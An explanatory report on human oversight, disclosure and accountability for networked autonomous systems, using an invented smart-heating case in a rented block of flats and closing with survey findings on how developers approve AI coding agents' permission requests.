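# Human control over networked autonomous systems, and who answers for what they do

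## What networked autonomous systems are, and who takes part in them

A networked autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses some of its own actions and relies on a network of other devices, services or agents to carry them out. Examples include robotaxis, drone fleets, heating controllers that learn a household's habits, and AI agents that write software or book travel. A plain thermostat is not one, because it only switches the heating on below one temperature and off above another, and it needs no network to do so. Because networked autonomous systems act between instructions and through equipment that belongs to other people, they raise the practical questions of what control people have over them and who must answer when they do harm.

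In this report, "autonomous" has only its engineering sense. An autonomous machine can do complex work for long periods, in surroundings that nobody can fully predict, without a person directing each step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), philosophers use the word for something more demanding, a person's capacity to act on her own thoughts and motives.

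In an invented example, a landlord installs a heating system in a rented block of thirty flats. Each flat has a wall thermostat with temperature and motion sensors, and motorised valves on the radiators. One heat pump in the basement serves the whole block. Over some weeks, a program learns when each household gets up, goes out and comes home, and it warms the rooms in advance. The system's maker pays a cloud supplier for the servers that run the program. An energy company pays the landlord for the right to turn the heat down during peak demand.

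The tenants now live with a machine whose behaviour depends on computers in another city. If the connection drops, the thermostat falls back on old instructions, and a tenant may notice only that the flat is cold at six. The maker can also change the system after the sale by sending out a new version overnight, and the same thermostat at the same setting will heat the room differently the next morning. Several parties can control the same valve. When a tenant turns the heat up while the energy company is turning it down, somebody at the maker has already decided, long before, which command takes priority.

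### From hidden computers to networks of agents

The idea of filling buildings with connected computers goes back to Mark Weiser of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, who coined the term "ubiquitous computing" in 1988. In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, Weiser (1991) planned for hundreds of computers per room and hoped that people would stop noticing them, as they had stopped noticing electric motors. He observed that the shop manual of a typical car listed 22 motors and 25 solenoids, and a driver gains nothing by knowing when one of them runs. He expected thermostats, ovens and light switches to join the same network. Weiser thought people would benefit from not noticing the computers because they could attend to other things, but in an aside about installing software he conceded that "it may be impossible to find all the computers in a room". People have to find a computer before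 they can question or stop it. Weiser's machines decided little. For example, a door opened when a badge identified its wearer, and he stressed that none of this needed a revolution in artificial intelligence.

In October 2001 IBM warned that software was growing too complex for skilled staff to install, tune and maintain. It proposed "autonomic computing", in which systems manage themselves, and named it after the part of the nervous system that regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003), by two IBM researchers, describes how it would work. People supply the goals, and a manager program monitors a resource such as a database, analyses what it finds, plans a change and carries it out. In the paper's example, an accounting system installs an upgrade of five modules, and tests find faulty output in three of them. The system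 returns to the old version, and a diagnostic component works out which module is to blame and sends a report to a human developer.

Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control gradually, with programs first gathering information, then suggesting actions, and later making the lower-level decisions themselves. Components would also look for partners by function ("find a reputable translation service") and choose a specific one only when they needed it. Kephart and Chess acknowledged that such systems would be hard to test, because nobody could build a test system as large and complicated as the real one, and that testing would be even harder where a system extended across companies.

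Thirty-six scholars, among them engineers, lawyers, ethicists and geographers, met in Cincinnati on 3 and 4 March 2010 to discuss the ethics of hidden machines and autonomous machines together. The workshop was called *Ethical Guidance for Research and Application of Pervasive and Autonomous Information Technology*. In its grant abstract, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) described small wireless computers in carpets, food packaging and paperback books, and expected some of them to be autonomous as well. Kenneth Pimple, who directed the project, reported on the workshop in *Surrounded By Machines* (2011). He was troubled by machines that drop out of our awareness, and perhaps more by machines that make choices without direct human intervention.

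One of the workshop's cases was the Presence Clock, a pair of connected clocks, one in an elderly person's home and one in a relative's. Lights on each clock show roughly how long somebody spent near the other one during each hour. The clock can spare a frail person a move into care, but a relative may also insist on it when the frail person never wanted it. It makes no decisions of its own, so the case only covers how systems can operate out of sight. The computer scientist Keith Miller dealt with systems that make decisions in a talk that led to a set of rules on moral responsibility for computing artifacts.

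Engen, Pickering and Walland (2016) argued in *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks; Impacts and Trust Implications* that smart homes did not yet meet the definition above. In their view, the home systems of the time automated tasks but only acted as intermediaries between the occupants and their appliances. They thought a home would become a true network of humans and machines once its devices could learn behaviour, suggest activities and operate with some autonomy. They treated machine agency as a matter of degree, which depends on what a machine can do, how open-ended its activities are and how far it can interact with others.

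The heating system ranks low on open-endedness because it can only move heat. An AI agent ranks high on all of these. It is usually a large language model with access to software tools. It takes a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, calls remote services and may pass parts of the job to other agents. Kephart and Chess had already proposed treating their self-managing components as software agents, but those components had narrow jobs, while a language-model agent will accept almost any instruction, including one from another agent.

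### The parties, and what each can do

A user is a person who gives the system instructions or settings, or for whom it acts. In the block of flats, the users are the tenants. A bystander is someone the system senses or affects who did not set it up and may not know about it, such as a guest asleep on the sofa under the motion sensor. The maker, which EU product law calls the "manufacturer", designs the system and places it on the market. The operator runs the system day to day and can command, supervise or stop it, and the deployer decides to use it for a purpose of its own. The landlord is both deployer and operator. The energy company fits none of these roles neatly, because it commands the heating for a few hours on cold evenings but otherwise has no part in running it.

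Job titles are therefore a poor guide to control. It is better to write down what each party can actually do.

| Party | Can see | Can set | Can command | Can update | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant (user) | Room temperature and target in own flat | Target temperature, within the landlord's limits | More or less heat in own flat, except during a peak-hour cut | Nothing | Own radiators, by closing the valves by hand |
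| Landlord (deployer and operator) | Temperatures and fault reports for all flats | Upper and lower limits; whether to let the energy company in | Heat on or off in any flat | Nothing, though it can put an update off for two weeks | The whole system, at the heat pump |
| Maker | Sensor readings, learned schedules and error logs | Default settings; which command wins in a conflict | Any valve, for tests and repairs | Thermostat software and the learning program | The learning program, in one building or in all |
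| Cloud supplier | Traffic and load on its servers | Capacity and terms of its service | Nothing in the flats | Its own servers | The remote service, and with it the learning program |
| Energy company | The building's total power use | Peak hours and size of the cut, within its contract | Less heat in all flats at peak hours | Nothing | Its own cut, but not the heating |
| Visitor (bystander) | The wall thermostat, if she notices it | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

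No row in the table is complete. The landlord can shut everything down but cannot see why the program chilled a particular bedroom. The maker can see the reason and change it, but works from an office that may be in another country. The tenant feels the cold but has weaker commands than anyone else who can give them. The table also goes out of date, since a single update from the maker could take the dial away from the tenants or give the energy company another hour.

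### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose that on a January evening the energy company turns down the heating in a flat between five and eight o'clock. The eighty-year-old woman who lives there is sitting still in her chair, so the motion sensor doesn't detect her. The learning program, which the maker updated the week before, treats the flat as empty and lowers the temperature further. At eight the cloud service is down, so the command to restore the heating never arrives. She turns up the dial, but nothing happens, and by morning she is in hospital with hypothermia.

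Causal responsibility is the least demanding sense of the word. Everything that contributed to the outcome has it, including the sensor, the outage and the frost, and a person is not to blame just because they contributed.

Moral responsibility makes blame or praise appropriate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of it share at least three conditions: the person had a causal connection to the outcome and usually some control over it, could know and consider the possible consequences, and acted freely. The energy company's dispatcher controlled the cut but may have had no way of knowing about the woman in the chair. The maker's engineers didn't adjust her heating that night, but they could have foreseen that an old person might be sitting still.

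Accountability is an actor's duty to explain itself to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions. The forum might be a court, a regulator, a newspaper or a tenants' association. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes this definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Applying it means settling who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. An organisation may have to answer because of its position or because it alone can explain what happened, even if it is not at fault. The landlord could owe the woman's family an explanation without having done anything wrong.

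Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, with or without fault. People often confuse it with responsibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that focusing only on who pays leaves out much of what matters. For example, an insurer could pay the hospital bill without anyone learning that the program mistakes a motionless person for an absent one.

Some philosophers would include the machine itself among those who answer for what it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that artificial agents can be accountable without being responsible, much as we correct a dog without thinking it morally responsible. We could then modify or delete a badly behaved program without first finding a human at fault. Deborah Johnson replies that this draws attention away from the people who design and deploy the program. Her argument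 is stronger on Bovens's definition, because a heating controller cannot answer a forum's questions, and an AI agent can produce an explanation on request but has nothing obvious to lose if the forum rejects it. Even if deleting the program fixes the problem, somebody still has to account for having put it in the flats.

### The problem of many hands

In the mid-1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how blame becomes hard to assign when many people build a computer system. The part that visibly fails is often far removed from the decision that mattered. Cooper and colleagues set out the four levels at which she found this problem, and the January evening shows it at all four. Within the maker's company, no single person made every development decision. Different teams wrote the presence detection and the scheduling, perhaps on top of free code by strangers. The maker's program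 depends on the cloud supplier's and takes commands from the energy company's. And it is hard to say whether the fault lay in a sensor that cannot detect a motionless person, in the code that relied on the sensor, or in the connection between them.

The standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person, because each failure might have been survivable without the others.

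The Therac-25 did not use machine learning, which adds to the number of people involved. Cooper and colleagues show that different people define the task, collect the data, choose the model, tune it or monitor it in use, and that they often start from a model trained by another company, which also took many people to build. Machine learning also gives developers a new excuse. In Cooper and colleagues' example, the developers of a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 percent can dismiss any particular mistake as one of the errors they had predicted. The maker of the heating system could likewise dismiss what happened to the woman in the chair. It is then unclear whether the maker owes an explanation to her alone or to every tenant who sits still for long periods and ran the same risk.

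In his 2010 workshop talk, "The problem of many hands when some of the hands are robotic", Miller worried, as Pimple reports it, that when a machine makes a decision, people will be tempted to blame it and let its designers and deployers escape responsibility. Nissenbaum had compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet plays a causal part but intends nothing. If systems choose their partners while running, as Kephart and Chess proposed, responsibility is even harder to assign because nobody can list the participants in advance. An investigator has to reconstruct the list from records, which may not exist.

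Someone may still be responsible in these cases. Several people in the Therac-25 case could have acted differently, and Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through borrowed models as a technical challenge that people can meet. The problem of many hands is mostly the difficulty of finding out who is responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias made a stronger claim, describing a growing "responsibility gap". He argued that the less people can control or intervene in what a machine does, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. If he is right, even a perfect investigation would find no one to blame for some accidents.

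### Why the system has to defer to people

Only the woman in the chair knew that evening that the flat was occupied and too cold. Bellotti and Edwards (2001), in *Intelligibility and Accountability*, based a general argument on this kind of knowledge. A system can measure a room's temperature, they wrote, but it cannot determine when the room is too hot, because that depends on the people in it. One may have just come back from a jog, while two others disagree and keep turning the dial against each other. Much of what matters about people cannot be sensed, so a system that acts for them must be able to defer to them, and they can take over sensibly only if they understand what it is doing. An ordinary thermostat meets this need because it hangs in a known place and shows its target, so anyone in a sweltering room with a reasonable setting can work out that the cooling has failed. A learning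 controller weakens the argument a little, since every turn of the dial gives it information about the household. But data from past evenings cannot reveal today's jog, and learning tenants' preferences cannot settle whether the energy company's wishes should override them. Bellotti and Edwards derived four design principles from the argument: inform the user of the system's current capabilities and understandings, provide feedback, enforce identity and action disclosure, and provide control to the user.

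## Letting people know what the system is and what it is doing

Bellotti and Edwards hold that a system acting on inferences must let people see what it has concluded, on what evidence, and what it does as a result. They call this intelligibility. The thermostat gave the woman in the chair almost none of it. It showed the room temperature and the target, but not that a program was treating her flat as empty.

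### Unnoticed recording and unnoticed visitors

EuroPARC, a Xerox laboratory in Cambridge, England, once ran a system called PEPYS, which recorded information about its researchers and inferred, often wrongly, what they were doing. It gave them no sign that it was running. Bellotti took part in a study to evaluate PEPYS and was surprised to find that it had recorded her movements before she volunteered to use it. Some of the laboratory's researchers reacted badly to such incidents. Tenants are unlikely to notice a system built into their walls if computing researchers can overlook one in their own building.

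At Apple Computer, staff shared folders on their hard drives, and a system played sounds when other people opened them. Although the owners had chosen to share the folders, some were disturbed to hear how often strangers went into them, and some felt invaded. The owners had known that other people could open the folders, but they did not know how often anyone did until they heard the sounds. Bellotti and Edwards give no numbers, and part of their account comes from a conversation with the researcher who described the system, so this is only an anecdote.

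Bellotti and Sellen (1993), in *Design for Privacy in Ubiquitous Computing Environments*, explained why such surprises happen. Face to face, you can usually see anyone who can see you, and you adjust your behaviour accordingly. Technology can let someone see you when you can't see them. EuroPARC had put cameras, monitors, microphones and speakers in every office, and two colleagues could leave a video connection open indefinitely. If one switched off her camera, the other easily forgot that she could still see him.

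Bellotti and Sellen also described "dissociation", in which people see the result of an action but cannot tell who took it. The tenant whose flat is getting colder cannot tell from the temperature whether the cause is the learning program, the energy company, the landlord or a broken valve.

### The awareness checklist

To deal with these problems, Bellotti and Sellen asked designers to tell people about four things: what the system captures, what it does with the information (which they called "construction"), who and what has access to it, and for what purposes. Bellotti and Edwards later added several more, including the identity of those taking part, the start and end of a session, and what the system can do. Together they give a checklist that a specifier can apply to any networked autonomous system. A person whom the system affects should be able to find out:

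- Presence: whether a system is here, and who runs it.
- Capture: what it senses, and when.
- Inference: what it currently takes to be the case, and on what evidence.
- Access: which people, companies and programs can see the readings and the inferences.
- Purpose: what they use them for, and how long they keep them.
- Capability: what the system can do here, and what it cannot do or detect.
- Actors: who gave the command that is now in force.
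- Sessions: when the present state of affairs began and when it will end.

Bellotti and Sellen argue that capture matters most for privacy and that the other answers depend on it. For example, nobody can judge who should have access to the readings without knowing what the readings are. Purpose is the hardest to show because it lies outside the system. A label can state that a motion sensor serves the heating, but no display can prove that the landlord isn't also using the readings to catch a tenant who sublets. People can only infer the purpose from what the system stores and who looks at the data. Bellotti and Sellen accepted that technology can't control purposes, and relied on social pressure against misuse.

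Sessions are easy to forget because many systems seem to have none. Bellotti and Edwards argue that when a system detects someone's mobile device, it should notify her that she has in effect arrived somewhere and tell her what that means. In their example of a conference where devices share notes automatically, people may want to know whether the devices use infrared, which needs a line of sight, or radio, which needs only proximity and could include someone behind a partition. The energy company's peak-hour cut is also a session. It starts at five and ends at eight, and the tenant has as much reason to know those times as she would for a planned power cut.

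Not every item will apply to every system. Bellotti and Edwards allow designers to leave items out, for instance because showing them would slow the system too much, but want them to make that decision explicitly.

Some items also have to be included in the design before anyone draws a screen. Bellotti and Edwards wrote their essay in reply to a proposal by Dey, Salber and Abowd to build such systems from separate components, with sensing and inference in some and actions in others. This simplifies the engineering, but the component that acts may receive a conclusion without the reasons for it. In the heating system, the presence detector might send the scheduler "empty", and the scheduler might send the thermostat a lower target. The thermostat then cannot show why the target changed, however good its screen is. The energy company's command also arrives as a lower target, without the company's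 name. The specification therefore has to require each component to pass on its evidence, the time and the source of the command along with the result. If the components belong to different companies, their contracts have to include this requirement.

### What households want to know, and when

The most useful long-term evidence comes from *Evolving Needs in IoT Control and Accountability* (2018). The researchers equipped 12 households with do-it-yourself smart home systems for two years and studied how the occupants kept track of what the systems were doing. At first the participants wanted detail and used a web dashboard to find it. Later they relied on phones and ambient displays, which sit in the background of a room, and paid attention only when something went wrong. The researchers call this "management by exception". The participants' privacy needs also changed.

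Displays of this kind usually show the system's state in technical terms. The study concluded that people need an account that relates the system to their own activities and routines, even if it is technically incomplete. A tenant learns very little from "Valve 12 percent open". The message "Heating reduced because nobody has moved since 4.40" omits the valve position but lets her see what is wrong. *The Catch(es) with Smart Home* (Jakobi et al., 2017), a related study of 14 households over 18 months, recommended flexible displays that can adapt to people's changing demands.

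Both samples are small, and people who install a system themselves have a reason to study its dashboard. A tenant who moves into the block during the system's third winter is new to the system and at the stage where people want detail, but the landlord stopped looking at the dashboard two years ago and may never have thought of giving her access.

Jakobi's doctoral thesis, *Incorporating usable privacy into connected devices* (2019), covered smart meters, smartphones and connected cars as well as homes. Its participants worried less about raw data than about what somebody could infer from them, and Jakobi recommends telling people how disclosure could affect their lives. For example, a tenant may not mind a sensor that logs movement but may well mind that the log shows when she sleeps and whether somebody stayed the night.

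Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019), in *Breaching the future*, asked 32 people in two workshops to react to invented scenes from the life of a man called Donald, whose home runs itself. In one scene, the windows open automatically to regulate the temperature, but they seem to Donald to open at random because the system never tells him which variables it uses. The discussions revealed an expectation that people should be able to understand what their home is doing. The participants were university staff and visitors to a technology festival, and the scenes were deliberately extreme, so the study is better evidence of what people expect than of what they would do. Nilsson and colleagues also cite evidence of this problem with a real device, a study in which Yang and Newman found that users of the Nest learning thermostat often had difficulty understanding its behaviour.

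The program could also show how certain it is, but the maker would have to test such a message on tenants before relying on it. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2020) had people act out situations with an AI agent that automates household routines. Participants interpreted the agent's confidence in various ways, and these interpretations, together with their own ideas of how the agent worked, affected what they wanted it to tell them. Tenants could likewise read "70 percent sure the flat is empty" as a warning or as reassurance.

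### Constant display, alerts and answers on request

Bellotti and Sellen list eleven criteria for judging a design, including two that are hard to meet together: people should notice the information, and it should not distract them. EuroPARC struggled with this in its common room, where a camera sent video to people elsewhere in the building. A monitor beside the camera showed passers-by how they looked on it, but the monitor could distract them and could not show who was watching or when. The laboratory also used a mannequin called Toby, which drew attention because it looked like another person in the room. The camera was at first inside Toby's head, but some visitors thought somebody had deliberately hidden it, so the laboratory moved it to the mannequin's shoulder.

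Constant display suits facts that nobody should have to ask about, such as the presence of a sensor or a heating cut in progress. Alerts suit changes, but people differ in how they want to receive them. After interviewing eight households that had lived with connected devices, Abbott (2023) recommended asking people their preferences, because the best form of notification depends on the message and the situation. Answers on request suit detail, such as a list of everyone who looked at the readings last month, but they only help people who know there is something to ask about.

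Another of Bellotti and Sellen's criteria is timing, which means that information should arrive when a person is most likely to need control and able to use it. A clause about peak-hour cuts in a lease signed three years earlier does not meet this criterion, even if the tenant read it.

Alerts alone may not be enough even once people have settled in, despite the 12 households' preference for management by exception, because an automatic alert depends on the system detecting that something is wrong. On the January evening, the learning program's data indicated that the flat was empty, so the falling temperature was the intended result and an alert for "unexpected cooling" would not have gone off. Often only a person who can compare the system's inference with the room can see that it is wrong, and she can do so only if the system displays it. The constant display should therefore include the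 inference, at least wherever a wrong one could hurt someone.

### Telling tenants and visitors

Alerts normally go to the account holder, who in rented housing may be the landlord. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020), a study of how connected devices affect relationships between people, found that unclear documentation leaves users with conflicting ideas about how devices behave, what data they collect, and how people may properly use them. Many devices also lack options for households whose members have different responsibilities or privacy concerns. Sending all information to one account holder is likely to make such disagreements worse.

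EuroPARC's regular staff mostly did not mind the common-room camera, but Bellotti and Sellen noticed that newcomers might, and that the monitor beside it made sense only to someone who already knew about the video network. In *Ethical Guidelines for Ubiquitous Computing*, the writer Adam Greenfield argues that anyone who encounters a system should be able to ask at once who owns it, what it is for and what it can do. He also wants systems capable of surveillance to signal their presence clearly enough for people to stay out of their range.

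Designers are still working out how to show people what these systems are and what they are doing. In a 2025 dissertation, Windl proposed signals that let household robots show privacy-relevant states, interactive privacy labels for smart home devices, and a physical privacy hub that works across different makers' products. She also tested the hub outside the laboratory. Her model of privacy concerns includes personal, technological and situational factors, which suggests that no single notice will suit everybody. A landlord can easily check whether ordinary visitors notice a given label by asking a few of them, as they leave, what in the flat had been sensing them.

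Giving more people more information can itself invade privacy. One of Bellotti and Sellen's criteria is that information given to one person should not compromise the privacy of another. A guest who asks about the thermostat should learn that it detects motion and that the landlord runs it, but not when the tenant is usually out. The tenant should see what the program infers about her own flat. The landlord needs to know that a flat is too cold, but he can learn this without a record of when its occupant last moved.

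### The objection that disclosure defeats automation

People buy automatic systems so that they can think about something else, and Weiser hoped that computers would disappear from notice. A system that explained every action would take up the attention it was supposed to save. Greenfield wants systems to disclose themselves, but he thinks that asking people to consent each time a system transmits something about them would mean constant, exasperating interruption, and that a person should be able to boil a kettle without confirming that she wants to. Bellotti and Edwards raise the same objection to their own position. A system that must always defer to people will give them too much to deal with, and one that acts but keeps checking with them will annoy them.

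Greenfield proposes letting people query the system instead of having it prompt them, so that the information is available but nobody has to read it. Bellotti and Edwards use the example of automatic correction in Microsoft Word, which most people they knew found infuriating, mainly because it was hard to stop or to correct when it got things wrong. How much the system involves a person should therefore depend on how much doubt there is about what that person wants. Where there is little doubt, the system can act without asking, provided that the person can easily correct the result.

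The evidence from the 12 households partly supports both sides. Participants stopped consulting the dashboard, so a design that demanded constant attention would have failed them. But they had used its details earlier to learn how the system worked, and they still wanted to know when things went wrong. The study's case for socially meaningful information also weakens the objection, because one sentence about the household's routine takes less effort to read than a page of sensor values.

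The objection is therefore much stronger against interruptions than against a visible label or a line on a screen. It becomes more serious as the number of systems grows. A tenant with one thermostat can glance at one line of text, but with forty connected devices from a dozen makers she would have forty lines, and somebody has to decide which she sees first. An AI agent makes this harder, because a single instruction can set off dozens of steps through other companies' services. Showing the person what the agent has done in her name, and what it is about to do that she could not reverse, is more useful than listing every step.

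### What EU law requires

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers connected products and related digital services. Before someone buys, rents or leases such a product, the seller or lessor must tell them the type and rough amount of data it can generate, whether it does so continuously, where it can store the data and for how long, and how to retrieve or erase the data. For a related service, such as the maker's learning program, the provider must also disclose who will hold the data, whether that party expects to use them and for what purposes. Users can obtain the data free of charge and have the holder share them with another company. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to give users easy access to the data, directly from the product where this is relevant and technically feasible.

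Under the Act, users are people who own a connected product, hold temporary rights to use it under a contract, or receive a related service. A tenant probably qualifies if her lease gives her the use of the thermostat, but her guest does not. The Act's recitals exclude information that a company derives from the data through substantial further work, such as the use of complex proprietary algorithms. The woman in the chair could therefore demand the motion readings, but perhaps not the conclusion that her flat was empty. Data protection law may help her, since an inference about an identifiable person can be personal data, and she has a right to a copy of her personal data. However, the company normally has a month to reply, which is far too slow to help her on a cold evening.

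Since August 2026, a separate rule, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless a reasonably observant person would find it obvious. This fits a chatbot that handles tenants' complaints or an AI agent that telephones a plumber for the landlord, but hardly fits a heating program that converses with nobody. The rule deals with part of the checklist's item on presence. The plumber learns that the caller is a machine, but under this rule alone he does not learn who else receives the conversation or what the agent has inferred about him.

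### Applying the checklist to the tenants

| Item | What the tenant can learn now | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | There is a thermostat on the wall | A label naming the landlord as operator, the maker and the energy company |
| Capture | The thermostat measures temperature | A visible mark on the motion sensor, with a line on what it detects |
| Inference | Nothing | "No movement since 4.40. Flat treated as empty." |
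| Access | Nothing | A list, on request, of who can see the readings and who has looked |
| Purpose | Whatever the lease happens to mention | Stated uses, and the landlord's written promise not to add others |
| Capability | The dial appears to work at all times | A notice that the sensor misses people who sit still, and that the dial has no effect during a cut |
| Actors | Nothing | The name of the party whose command is in force |
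| Sessions | Nothing | The start and end times of the cut |

If the woman had been shown the information in the right-hand column, she could have seen before six that the program was treating her flat as empty, and walked past the sensor to correct it. The energy company would have needed to send the end time of the cut in advance, because the cloud service was down at eight and a message sent then would have been lost along with the command to restore the heating. If the company's original command had included the end time, the thermostat could have stored it at five and shown at eight that the heating should be back on and that the connection was down.

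Text on a small screen may not help an eighty-year-old with poor eyesight in a dark hall. She might need a light or a spoken message, and the maker should test these with people her age. She would also have needed a working dial, or somebody to call who could turn the heating back on.

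## Giving people a choice over what the system does

When the woman in the chair turned up the dial, the heating stayed low because the energy company's command still had priority. The dial was the only control she had, and she used it too late. The landlord and the maker could have given her better controls that worked earlier, such as a minimum temperature she could set that nobody could override, a question to answer on the thermostat before the program treated the flat as empty, or a radiator valve she could open by hand.

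### From advance settings to manual control

People can choose settings and limits long before a system acts. Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, call this configuration and point out that it depends on somebody anticipating what people will need. Configuration takes little effort, because one setting can govern thousands of later actions. However, settings go out of date, and Bellotti and Edwards observe that people are very poor at remembering to update the information a system holds about them, even something as stable as whose calls they will accept. Limits tend to last better than preferences. A tenant who has entered her working hours must change them when she retires, but a rule that her home must never fall below 18 degrees still protects her.

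With approval, the system proposes a single action and a person accepts or refuses it. *Explorations of Autonomy* (Ball and Callaghan, 2012) reproduces a ten-point scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that includes two versions of this. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. The difference matters most when nobody answers. If a thermostat displays "Nobody home? Turn the heating down?" and the person at home has dozed off, a level 5 system leaves the heating on, while a level 6 system turns it down.

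Correction changes what the system is already doing. Schmidt and Herrmann call it intervention, and say that it should be quick to start and take effect at once. They also want it to be clear whether a change is temporary or permanent. For example, a commuter who steers an automated car down a different road may want a detour that morning, or a new regular route because of a new job. Similarly, if a tenant turns up a learning thermostat because she has flu, the program may record 23 degrees as her usual bedroom temperature. Two buttons, "tonight" and "from now on", would let her specify how long the change should last.

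Schmidt and Herrmann note that after a system acts, people may be unable to reverse the action itself but still able to reverse its effects. The maker can restore last week's heating schedule in a second, but the cold flat needs hours to warm up, and nobody can undo a night of hypothermia. Similarly, a user can recover a file that an AI agent edited if she has kept the earlier version, but she cannot recall a message it sent once somebody has read it.

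Finally, a person can switch the automation off and do the job herself. Schmidt and Herrmann warn against a plain on/off switch. Some lorry drivers turn off the system that brakes when they get too close to the vehicle in front, forget to turn it on again, and later crash. Manual control therefore needs a reminder or a set time when the automation resumes. If the heating automation resumed at midnight, it could chill the woman a second time, so the thermostat should show when it will resume and let her postpone it. Manual control must also work without the network, because people are likely to need it when the connection is down. An emergency stop is an extreme form of the same choice, and often belongs to a professional supervisor.

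### When the system should ask

Bellotti and Edwards would let a system act when there is only slight doubt about what a person wants, as long as she can correct what it does. If the doubt is significant, the system should ask her to confirm the action first. If there is no real basis for guessing, it should offer her the available options.

This rule ignores how serious a mistake would be. A one percent chance of error matters little when the system is choosing background music, but it matters a lot when the system is turning off a frail person's heating in January. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, considered both the chance of a mistake and its seriousness. His program LookOut read a user's email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule an appointment. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened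 the calendar with a draft appointment.

Horvitz began with four outcomes: the system acts or does not act, and the user either wants the action or does not. He gave each outcome a value between zero and one, called its utility. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility of acting is

*p* × (utility of a wanted action) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of an unwanted action).

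The expected utility of not acting has the same form. Horvitz then added asking as another option, and the system chooses whichever option has the highest expected utility. This usually produces two thresholds. The system does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

A simpler version counts only losses. Suppose that the heating program is about to turn down the heat in a flat that seems empty. Let *p* be the chance that the tenant would want this, *C* the loss from turning the heat down when she wants it left on, *B* the loss from leaving it on when she wants it turned down, and *q* the loss from asking her. The average loss is (1 − *p*)*C* from acting, *pB* from not acting, and *q* from asking, provided that she answers correctly. Let *C* = 50, *B* = 5 and *q* = 1, so that chilling a tenant is ten times as bad as heating an empty flat, and a question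 is a small nuisance.

Asking is better than doing nothing when *q* is less than *pB*, which here means *p* is above 0.2. Asking is better than acting without asking when *q* is less than (1 − *p*)*C*, which here means *p* is below 0.98. The program should therefore ask when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.98.

| Chance that the tenant wants it | Cost of acting | Cost of not acting | Best choice if asking costs 1 | Best choice if asking costs 5 |
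|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 45 | 0.5 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 0.60 | 20 | 3 | Ask | Do nothing |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 4.75 | Ask | Act |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 4.95 | Act | Act |

Asking stops being worthwhile once the penalty for asking, *q*, reaches *BC*/(*B* + *C*), which is about 4.5 with these numbers. If *q* is 5, the program should never ask, and should act only when (1 − *p*)*C* is smaller than *pB*, which happens when *p* is above 50/55, or about 0.91.

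Questions become more tiresome as a person has to answer more of them, so a maker who adds one for every small risk makes them all more tiresome, including the few that could prevent real harm. In the calculation, raising *q* from 1 to 2 lowers the upper threshold only from 0.98 to 0.96 but doubles the lower one from 0.2 to 0.4. The maker should therefore start by dropping questions about actions that the tenant probably does not want and that would save little.

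Higher stakes have the opposite effect. If the tenant is frail and the night is freezing, *C* might be 5,000, and the program should ask even when it calculates a 99.9 percent probability that the flat is empty. But a program that cannot detect people who sit still could put that probability at 99.99 percent every time the woman reads a book, and so never ask her. Before relying on such numbers, the maker has to check how often flats that the program treated as empty were occupied.

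The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers, since the tenant may be out when the question appears on the wall. If a LookOut user did not respond, the question disappeared and the program did nothing. For the heating, the equivalent is to leave the heat on, which wastes some energy but harms nobody. A message to the tenant's phone might get an answer while she is at work, but it will not help a tenant who has no phone.

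LookOut's users could set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. That was reasonable for a program with one user, who both benefited from its help and put up with its mistakes. In the block of flats, if the rent includes heating, the landlord pays for heating an empty flat, while the tenant suffers if the program lets an occupied one get cold. Whoever sets *B* and *C* decides how to weigh the landlord's savings against the tenant's discomfort.

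### How users of AI agents respond to requests

Recent evidence of how people handle frequent permission requests comes from AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent that they skimmed them, and 21 percent that they approved them by default; respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

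Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of action that an agent might take. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one kind without close review. The share who did so for a given kind ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for access to the internet and connected services. Developers who carefully reviewed the code an agent wrote were not significantly more careful about its actions. Sixty-one percent of them often approved at least one kind without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. This matters because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

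Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests without close review.

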